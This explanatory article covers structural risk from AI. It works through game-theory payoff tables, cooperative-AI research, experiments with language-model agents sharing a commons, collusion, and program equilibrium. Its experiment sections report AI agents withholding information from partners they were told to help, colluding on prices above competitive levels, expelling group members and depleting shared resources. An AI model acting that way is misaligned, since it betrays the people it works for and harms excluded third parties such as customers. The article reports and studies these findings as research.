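# Technical research aimed at structural risk from AI

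## What structural risk is and how technology might reduce it

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that comes from the incentives and environment in which people, companies and states act. It differs from accident risk, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and from misuse risk, where somebody uses a system to do harm on purpose. Structural harm can occur even when everyone involved is competent and means well. For example, a company might cut its safety testing because its rivals have cut theirs, or a nuclear crisis might escalate because better sensors have led both sides to doubt that their missiles would survive a first strike.

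Researchers who study structural risk have mostly looked for political remedies, such as treaties and regulators. A smaller group has asked what engineers and computer scientists could contribute, for instance by building tools that let rivals check each other's compliance with a deal.

### The 2019 article

The idea of structural risk took its present form in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short Lawfare article in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting every danger from AI into accidents and misuse. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policymakers then choose remedies that fit that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer, and there are better places to intervene earlier in it.

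Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the European railway system of 1914. Armies mobilised by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to decide quickly and could not mobilise only partially. On one prominent reading, this helped to turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways mattered. The example is useful either way, since nobody misused the trains and they ran as designed.

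The misuse, accident and structural perspectives differ in the changes they lead people to imagine. Someone worried about misuse imagines a malicious person without access to the technology, while someone worried about accidents imagines a more patient or cautious engineer. In both cases one agent behaves differently and the danger falls a good deal. Zwetsloot and Dafoe started instead from situations in which the level of risk would stay about the same after one agent changed. This gives the one-agent test, which is whether the risk would drop much if any single participant behaved better. They compared such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Six years later, a Google DeepMind team that included Dafoe restated the test in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025).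 In their version, a harm is structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (the match between its aims and its developer's) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

AI and structure influence each other. In one direction, AI changes the situation that decision-makers face. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's ability to retaliate after an attack. AI that processes sensor data quickly might let a state find the submarines, missiles and command centres its rival needs to retaliate, and a government that fears for its weapons has a reason to escalate first, even if its aims are defensive. The resulting war might involve no AI-controlled weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discussed cyber conflict, where AI may help attackers more than defenders, and economic effects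 such as monopoly, if AI favours large firms. They said the plausibility of the nuclear scenario remained to be seen. Much of the evidence for AI's effects on structure is also tentative. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools available to AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, the structural risks of such programs were still mostly theoretical in March 2026.

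In the other direction, existing pressures shape how people build and use AI. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that more and better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies this reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced AI. It argues that a company can complete every safety process it has and still drift towards failure, because the drift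 happens through those same processes. The argument draws on three past technological disasters, so it depends on how closely AI companies resemble the organisations involved.

The Uber case also shows how blurred the category is. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, though one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. The post lists the crash under structural causes but adds that "accident" also describes it well. A commenter objected that engineers who disable a brake must have realised this made the car less safe, and so chose to put appearances first. The post's author largely agreed, and came to think it more useful to ask how far malice, incompetence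 and incentives each contributed to a given failure.

Technical safety plans often leave out structural risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, explicitly excludes structural risks from its list of targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a related category, systemic risks, but defines it by widespread deployment, not by the incentives behind the harm. Shah and colleagues put structural risks out of scope because they "often require new norms or institutions", which an AI developer can do little to provide.

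Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended norms and institutions and listed what these require. The parties must see the problem in roughly the same way, agree which lines nobody may cross, and have both "technical means to monitor those lines" and enough political power to punish violators. Technical work was therefore one of several conditions from the start. Shah and colleagues similarly conceded that if researchers learn to align models to any target they choose, governments gain a way to hold models to rules too vague for ordinary code.

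### A payoff table

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can model a structural problem compactly. Suppose two AI developers, or two states, have agreed to limit some dangerous activity. Each party cooperates by keeping the limit or defects by breaking it. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each party.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
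|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which the parties gain from cooperating but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. It also contains a commitment problem, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so neither side has a reason to believe the other's promise. If only A switches to cooperating, its payoff drops from 1 to 0, while B gets 5 and has no reason to stop defecting.

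Now suppose there is an inspector, and A considers cheating while B keeps the agreement. With probability *p*, the inspector catches A, B stops cooperating, and A gets 1. With probability 1 − *p*, A escapes notice and gets 5. Cheating is therefore worth 5(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 5 − 4*p*, on average, while complying is worth 3. A does at least as well by complying when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*p*, or when *p* is at least one half. The agreement can therefore hold even if the inspector misses almost half of all cheating.

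The required probability of detection, *p*, rises with the gain from cheating. If a successful cheater would get 9 instead of 5, cheating is worth 9 − 8*p*, and the inspector must catch three cheaters in four. As the gain grows, *p* must approach certainty, which is why agreements are hardest to police when the winner expects to take everything. False alarms also raise the required probability. If the inspector wrongly accuses an honest party one time in five, and the agreement then collapses, complying is worth only 2.6, and *p* must reach 0.6 even when successful cheating yields 5. These figures assume that someone acts on the discovery before the cheater has secured the gain, because detection doesn't deter a cheater who can keep the 5 anyway.

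Changing a lone defector's payoff from 5 to 2 produces a different game. Cooperating is now the best reply to a cooperator (3 against 2), while defecting is still the best reply to a defector (1 against 0). This is called an assurance game because each side would cooperate if it were sure the other would. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* to A and defecting is worth 1 + *q*, so A should cooperate when *q* is above one half. Reassurance alone can therefore bring about cooperation, without any threat of punishment. In the original table, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*q*, so defecting is better even when A is certain that B will cooperate.

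It matters which game a pair of rivals is in, but outsiders often cannot tell. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would adopt weapons that choose their own targets only if its adversaries did and the speed of their machines put American forces at a disadvantage. Taken at face value, that is how a player in an assurance game thinks, but a government tempted to defect has good reason to talk the same way.

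### Four uses for a tool

In such a situation, a tool could inform one party of what another is doing. In the table, this raises *p*, the chance of catching a cheat, or *q*, the confidence of a party that would cooperate if it were sure the other would too. A tool could also bind a party to future conduct in a way that others can see. If both sides could bind themselves to cooperate exactly when the other does, the outcomes worth 5 and 0 would be impossible, leaving only 3 each or 1 each.

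A tool could also help a group decide what cooperating means. The table assumes that both sides already know this, but real negotiators spend much of their time working it out. A tool could also measure how bad different outcomes are. The numbers in the table are assumptions, and parties who misjudge an outcome will choose their strategy based on the wrong payoffs. Measurement would also help with harms that don't involve cheating, such as people gradually losing skills to machines, which may go unnoticed unless somebody keeps a record.

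These uses fit the conditions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe set for norms and institutions fairly well. Measurement helps people reach a shared definition of a problem, decision tools help them agree on limits, and monitoring tools show who has crossed them. The match is weakest for punishment. Self-enforcing commitments leave less to punish, but someone still has to persuade the parties to accept them. Critics also dispute whether any such tool changes a structure or only equips one more actor within it.

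### ARCHES and Critch's ranking

Andrew Critch, at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, at the Montreal institute Mila, made an early and wide-ranging case for technical work of this kind in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They described twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction, and declined to rank them. They classed each problem by the number of human parties delegating work and the number of AI systems doing it, and observed that most safety research concerned one human and one system.

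Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would stay as simple as one party using one AI system. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, they argued, outsiders will want a share of control, and the system's creators may disagree over its use. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, and rival laboratories will have reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that people might then coordinate by ordinary political means, as governments did when they signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. As a contrary example, they cited the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of interactions among competing firms' trading algorithms. They did not claim to know which precedent would hold, but they thought it wise to work out the technical side of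 many-party problems before people need the answers in an unstable world.

ARCHES covers all four uses of a tool. Critch and Krueger defined collaboration in overseeing AI as the exchange of reliable information and commitments, which covers informing and binding. To inform, they proposed research on what capacities a group would need to build a system that humanity could not stop, so that regulators would know whom to audit. To bind, they suggested that several parties share control of one system, which in the simplest version would run only after each party had entered a password. A developer that already shares control of a rival's system has less reason to race against it. They also imagined software to settle disagreements. If two laboratories could agree in advance on which would probably win a race, they could merge and give the likely winner slightly more say. To catch any widespread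 decline in human abilities, they called for agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy and the like.

These proposals had undergone little testing, and each came with a list of possible side effects. Software that moderates disagreements could manipulate people or push a committee into groupthink. A shared power to shut down a system that society depends on would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and collaboration can turn into collusion.

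In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten existing research fields on how much they would help prevent extinction or something comparably bad. He ordered them by social complexity, from settings with no human party to settings with many, and called the scores entirely subjective. Research on holding people accountable for the effects of AI systems got 8 out of 10, and computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, got 7. Preference learning, in which a system infers what a person wants, got 1 because Critch expected it mainly to speed up the release of products. He classed interpretability, which aims to make an AI system's reasoning legible to people, as a matter of one human and one system. He still gave it 8, because institutions that run on opaque AI may become opaque to one another and find it harder to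 cooperate.

The scores rested on the claim that lawmakers rarely require what looks impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unrealistic if the methods needed to meet it are ten years of research away, but this is harder if the methods already exist. A computer scientist can therefore strengthen a future rule by showing early, and without exaggeration, that companies could comply with it. In a comment on the post, Daniel Filan worried that this argument treats demands for regulation as legitimate by default, when some rules mainly protect established firms from competitors.

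Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned the low scores for alignment in a reply to Critch's post. He argued that if developers could reliably make an AI system do what its user wants, firms and governments could use such systems as they use staff, and systems acting for individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions need improving, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch answered that strengthening every individual actor does not make a society healthier and may bring about a bad outcome sooner. He thought AI systems also have to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair, or they give people new things to fight over. He added that Dafoe would call his concern structural risk. They disagreed about how well existing institutions, equipped with better AI, could manage the remaining problems, and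 neither had data to settle the question.

Critch was wary even of research on groups of AI systems. He gave 2 out of 10 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. He expected companies to use it to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, and he feared that machines that cooperate well with each other might leave people out. He made a partial exception for work on getting separately trained agents to cooperate when their tasks make them compete, the central problem in what researchers now call cooperative AI.

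## AI agents that must share a resource

Cooperative AI is research that aims to help people and AI systems find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named the field and set out a research programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Dafoe had co-written the 2019 article on structural risk, and most of his co-authors worked at DeepMind. They observed that AI research had concentrated on making individual systems more intelligent. They wanted comparable effort on social intelligence, a group's ability to solve its members' shared problems, and more work on mixed-motive games, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise.

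Dafoe and colleagues divided cooperative ability into four elements: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. One of their examples was traffic. A self-driving car needs understanding to work out that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't seen it, and communication to warn the cars behind about debris on the road. Commitment matters when one car would let another cross its lane, but only if the other car won't stop there. Institutions include norms, laws and arrangements such as congestion charges, which might leave drivers as a whole better off. The same elements apply to larger problems. Countries preparing for a pandemic might all gain from a deal to share medical supplies, but each will feel great pressure to break it in a crisis.

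Sharing a natural resource involves all four elements. Fishers on one lake have to predict each other's catches, agree on a limit and keep to it, perhaps with a rule for punishing anyone who doesn't. Economists and political scientists have studied such situations among people for decades. Since 2024, researchers have also studied them with language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots, in the role of the fishers.

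### The GovSim lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five AI agents share a lake. Each month every agent privately chooses how much fish to catch, the simulation reveals all the catches, and the agents then talk freely. At the end of the month the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts at most 12 months. GovSim has two other scenarios with the same numerical rules, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories that pollute a river.

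The regrowth rule determines the largest sustainable catch. If the stock is *h* tons and the agents together catch *H*, the remaining *h* − *H* tons grow to 2(*h* − *H*). The stock will be at least as large as before when 2(*h* − *H*) ≥ *h*, so *H* can be at most *h*/2. From a full lake, the group can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, which gives each agent 120 tons over a year. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

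The margin for error is small. If every agent takes 12 tons instead of 10, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 after one month and to 40 after two. In the third month, the agents try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40.

One agent can still gain by taking too much. If four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20, the remaining 40 tons regrow to 80. To refill the lake, the group must then limit itself to 30 tons the next month, or 6 tons each. The fifth agent gains 10 tons and loses 4, while each of the others loses 4, so the group as a whole is 10 tons worse off. The lake is therefore a mixed-motive game like the one in the previous section's payoff table, except that the agents play again every month and can respond to what the others did.

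Most language models of the time did badly. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three scenarios, using the same model for every agent in a run. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53%). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main results never did, and they typically exhausted the resource within a month or two.

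When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four most successful models, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. Slightly more than half of what the agents wrote to each other was negotiation, according to an automated classification that matched a human reader's labels 72% of the time. Models choosing a catch alone picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, so discussion seems to have made the agents more restrained than they were individually.

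Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral habit of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Survival time rose by four months on average, and total gain rose by 29 units. However, the simulation calculated the correct amount for the agents, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the moral idea and how much from the number. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses the same game to test methods of coordination, leaves the sentence out because it would give agents the reasoning that the method itself should produce.

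The cooperation that emerged was fragile. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the established agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### How later models manage a commons

GovSim's scores are for models from 2024, and newer models do better in a similar fishing scenario. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The lake lasted all 12 rounds, with at least one agent still fishing, in 72.5% of runs. The average survival rate for the thirteen models in GovSim's main results is about 13%. The comparison is rough, because Rehm used only the lake, the easiest of GovSim's scenarios, and changed some of the rules. The Anthropic and OpenAI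 models in the test were also smaller or older than those companies' best models in September 2026, so 72.5% may understate what the strongest systems can do.

Rehm made the game harder by making each agent need seven fish per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and drops out permanently when these run out. Under the stricter standard that no agent may drop out, the agents succeeded in only 52.5% of runs, although a full lake could supply 50 fish per round and they needed just 35.

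In another version, Rehm let the agents make laws. They wrote rules as short computer programs, tested them in a sandbox (a safe copy of the game) and voted on them, and the simulation enforced whatever passed. The success rate rose to 75%. But Rehm ran several such comparisons, and after a correction for the number of comparisons, the improvement could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21). When fish were scarce, in a lake whose capacity shrank to 65, the agents succeeded in 5% of runs with or without laws.

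Unequal power can undermine cooperation even among capable models. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents drew money from a shared pool that doubled every round, up to a limit. In one condition, all four had equal power and chose at the same time. In another, one agent, the "boss", saw the others' choices before making its own. In a third, one agent, the "king", also chose last but could take everything that remained. The table gives the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

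| Model | Equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The high scores among equals partly reflect an easier game. Borah's agents earned 1 point for every $3 they took out, but they also earned a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore meant giving up 0.75 points, for a net gain of only 0.25. GovSim's agents earn nothing that month for fish they leave in the lake. This may be why GPT-4o always succeeded among Borah's equals but sustained GovSim's resources only about half the time. The drop under a king is harder to explain this way, because the payoffs were the same in every condition. GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run among equals but exhausted it in about four rounds under a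 king. Each condition had only five runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Reasoning models and public goods

Several studies have found that language models contribute less to a common project when they reason at length. In a public goods game, each player decides how much of its money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. The group earns the most if everyone gives, but each player earns more by keeping its own money. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a single-round game with four players, GPT-4o cooperated much less when told to reason step by step, and that cooperation fell as the number of steps increased.

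Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied seven agents over 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into a pot that grew by a factor of 1.6. When all seven share one pot, each token contributed produces 1.6 tokens for the group but returns only about 0.23 to the giver. Agents could also join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish one another. Four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, with Llama-3.3-70B contributing the most. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, reasoning models trained to work through many written steps before answering, contributed 5.4 and 9.2. People in the earlier experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3.

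In the same results, however, the average contribution of OpenAI's o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though it still gave less than the conventional models. In another simulation of a shared harvest, described in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 survived almost to the 50-step limit, while smaller models collapsed early. Reasoning may help agents sustain a resource they will need later but discourage them from giving when free-riding benefits them. Differences in training also matter. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared models across 38 games and found that those from different companies and generations play competitive games alike but vary in how much they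 cooperate.

Recent models mostly defect in one-off dilemmas, as game theory recommends. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and all of them always defected, with or without extended reasoning. This doesn't show that the models would refuse to cooperate when cooperation benefits them. The paper also tested changes to the games that make cooperation rational for selfish players. Letting players sign contracts or hand their decisions to a trusted mediator worked best, while repeating the game worked much less well when partners changed. The models often justified cooperating by self-interest, which suggests that designers should worry more about the rules of the game than about the agents' generosity.

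Self-interest can't explain every failure, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten agents held different pieces of information and needed one another's pieces to finish tasks. Sending copies was free, and the agents were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups running on o3 completed 17% of the tasks possible with perfect cooperation, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. Across eight models, general capability did not predict this percentage.

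To distinguish unwillingness from incompetence, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, which showed it could do the rest of the task. When software made all the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15%. Yadav and colleagues concluded that the model was withholding information, and its written reasoning supported this. The result for o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, so the volume of automatic messages may have caused some of the failure. Small payments for sharing improved the performance of the models that withheld information.

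A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-4-Scout always contributed to a public good when given no past rounds, but only about 70% of the time when given 80. Llama-3.3-70B contributed every time in both conditions. A result from one model or a short game is therefore weak evidence about how agents will behave over months of real use.

### Unfamiliar partners

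An agent might cooperate in a test because it has learned that test's particular game and partners. DeepMind introduced Melting Pot, a set of test worlds for agents trained by reinforcement learning, to find out whether cooperation carries over to unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios, each combining a game world with a "background population" of other players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents may practise in the game world beforehand but don't meet the background players until the test. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to produce the background players, which reduced the human work needed to make new scenarios. Success seems to require trust, generosity, forgiveness, reciprocity, stubbornness and an understanding of deception.

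Concordia, a text-based simulator from the same company, was used for a 2024 contest that kept more of the test conditions hidden from entrants. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on entries from 25 teams. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on 14 new ones with different times, places, numbers of players and partners. The scenarios included merchants haggling over prices, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders. In some, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, which tested whether their cooperation could withstand a few uncooperative strangers. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to notice and follow the group's customs.

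The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline that the organisers had built to act rationally. The need for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour in a scenario each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their ability to persuade. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests the teams had tuned the agents to those scenarios.

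These are weaknesses of Gemma 2, a small model from 2024 with 9 billion parameters. To keep the contest fair, every team had to use it and could change only the code around it. Smith and colleagues noted that the model sometimes failed to produce relevant text. The contest therefore provides little evidence of how well today's strongest models persuade or enforce norms. Its lasting contribution is its method of testing agents with unfamiliar partners and scenarios, since scores with familiar ones were a poor predictor of those results.

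### Cooperation and collusion

The main objection to cooperative AI is that agents skilled at cooperating are also skilled at colluding. The previous section's payoff table for two AI developers also applies to two rival shops. Each shop gets 3 if both keep prices high, 5 if it alone undercuts the other, and 1 if both cut prices. An agent that is good at moving two developers from 1 each to 3 each could do the same for two shops. But the table leaves out the shops' customers. If high prices cost customers 6 in total, the shops gain 4 between them, and shops and customers together lose 2.

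*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, classes collusion as a danger of its own. The report distinguishes three ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goals fail to act together, conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate in ways that harm others. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely:

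- information asymmetries, when some agents know things that others don't;
- network effects, when a change in one part of a network spreads through the rest;
- selection pressures, when training or competition favours harmful behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between fast-acting agents;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, when a group develops goals or abilities that no member has alone;
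- multi-agent security, meaning the new kinds of attack that groups of agents make possible.

More cooperation reduces miscoordination and conflict, but it may increase collusion.

The report's case study of collusion is the German retail petrol market, where many filling stations handed pricing to algorithms. Language models can produce a similar result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

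Agents can also use cooperation to defeat a rival. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a conquest game in which players negotiate privately and can break their deals. When the researchers changed how their agents negotiated, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, at the expense of the other players.

Defenders of cooperative AI can reply that collusion is cooperation that leaves out some of the people it affects, so each case should be judged by who is left out. Sellers who fix prices leave out their customers, and an alliance in a conquest game leaves out the players it is meant to beat. Five agents that limit their catch leave out nobody in the simulation. Dafoe and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2020, warning that people could use cooperative skill to exclude others and that some cooperative abilities are close to the ability to coerce.

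The reply identifies which kinds of cooperation to avoid, but it doesn't separate the skills they require from those that useful cooperation requires. GovSim's agents conserved more when they could talk, and rival firms also fix prices by talking. Dafoe and colleagues called the problem of improving joint welfare well defined "for any given situation and set of agents", which assumes that someone has already decided who belongs in the set. Concordia's designers made such a decision when they treated a strike as cooperation among workers, although the strikers act together against their boss. Many people would agree with that choice and still object to a price cartel because of their views about employers and customers. Agents won't acquire those views just by becoming skilled at reaching agreements.

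Rehm's fishing experiment shows that a measure of success can hide the exclusion of some agents. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56, so it could supply 28 fish per round, exactly enough for four of the five agents. Rehm counted a run as successful if nobody starved, even if the agents had voted to expel a member. Extended reasoning and a common treasury of 100 spare units each raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had removed at least one member, while ten of the eleven with the treasury kept all five.

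The agents' willingness to exclude someone also depended on how the ballot presented the choice. Rehm presented an expulsion law in several forms. It passed 8% of the time when a preview named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come only in a later crisis and the preview named nobody. The gap remained when voters were given the law's full code, even though most of them correctly described the expulsion in their own words.

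## Programs that commit to cooperate

The contracts and mediators that worked best in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues relied on an outside enforcer. Rival companies and states often have no enforcer they both trust. Software offers a possible substitute, because one program's behaviour can depend on another program's code. A player who delegates a decision to a program and lets the other side read it makes a promise the other side can check before acting.

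Game theorists study this idea in program games, where each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's source code and then chooses an action for its player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The basic idea goes back at least to 1984, but the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named it and proved its central theorem.

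### The exact-copy program

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs in the first section's table, two such programs get 3 each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opponent's program defects.

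This assumes that the programs control what happens. In Tennenholtz's model, a single computer runs both programs, so neither player can show one program and use another. The computer doesn't have to determine who has broken a deal, but both players have to trust it to run the programs they submitted.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1, so the possible outcomes include lopsided ones. If A always cooperates and B cooperates 60% of the time, A averages 1.8 and B averages 3.8. A still has no reason to deviate if B's program punishes any change with defection. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) confirms, so players with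 readable programs still have to settle on cooperation.

The exact-copy program is also brittle. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches program games at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in an interview (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*) that an extra space breaks the match, as does rewording the rule without changing its meaning, for example to "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two people who write their programs separately will almost certainly end up defecting. Looser checks of the text, such as searching for a phrase that signals cooperation, are easy to fool. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

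### Simulating the opponent

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It could simulate the opponent and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability *e*, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

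With the payoffs in the first section, a program that always defects does worse against the simulating program than one that always cooperates, as long as *e* is below one half. The defector gets 5 when the simulating program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise. Its average is 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*, compared with 3 for the cooperator. When *e* is 0.1, the defector averages 1.4.

A subtler cheat cooperates at random with probability *q*. The simulating program then cooperates with probability *r* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, either outright or by copying. The cheat gets 3*r* on average when it cooperates and 1 + 4*r* when it defects, so overall it gets

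3*rq* + (1 − *q*)(1 + 4*r*) = *r*(4 − *q*) + 1 − *q* = (*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*)(4 − *q*) + 1 − *q*.

When *q* is 1, this equals 3. The curve bends downwards, and its slope at *q* = 1 is 1 − 3*e*. If *e* is at most one third, the cheat's payoff therefore rises throughout and never exceeds 3. If *e* is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02, so it does better by cheating occasionally than by always cooperating. The calculation covers any rival program that eventually halts and makes its random choices independently, because such a program cooperates against this one with some probability *q*.

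A smaller *e* means the program loses less to defectors but needs more computing. On average, two such programs run (1 − *e*)/*e* nested simulations before one stops, which is 9 when *e* is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. Filan thought this wasteful, and Oesterheld replied that software could often recognise the pattern and go straight to the answer. The program also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate regardless, earning 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. Oesterheld was unsure how much this matters, since a strategic opponent might submit a seemingly naive program as part of a larger scheme.

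Groups of three or more are harder. A program that simulates two opponents with probability 1 − *e* each starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average, so the number can grow without limit when *e* is small. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go. They proved that the programs can then sustain nearly all the outcomes covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Without the shared sequence they cannot, because two programs that need to punish a third together may get different results from their separate simulations, so that one punishes while the other keeps cooperating.

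### Proving what the opponent will do

A program can also decide whether to cooperate by searching for a mathematical proof about its opponent. In the simplest version, it searches for a proof that "if this program cooperates, the other one cooperates", cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. When it faces a copy of itself, both halves of the statement mean the same thing, so the proof is trivial. Extra spaces in the copy's code don't prevent cooperation, because the proof concerns what the code does.

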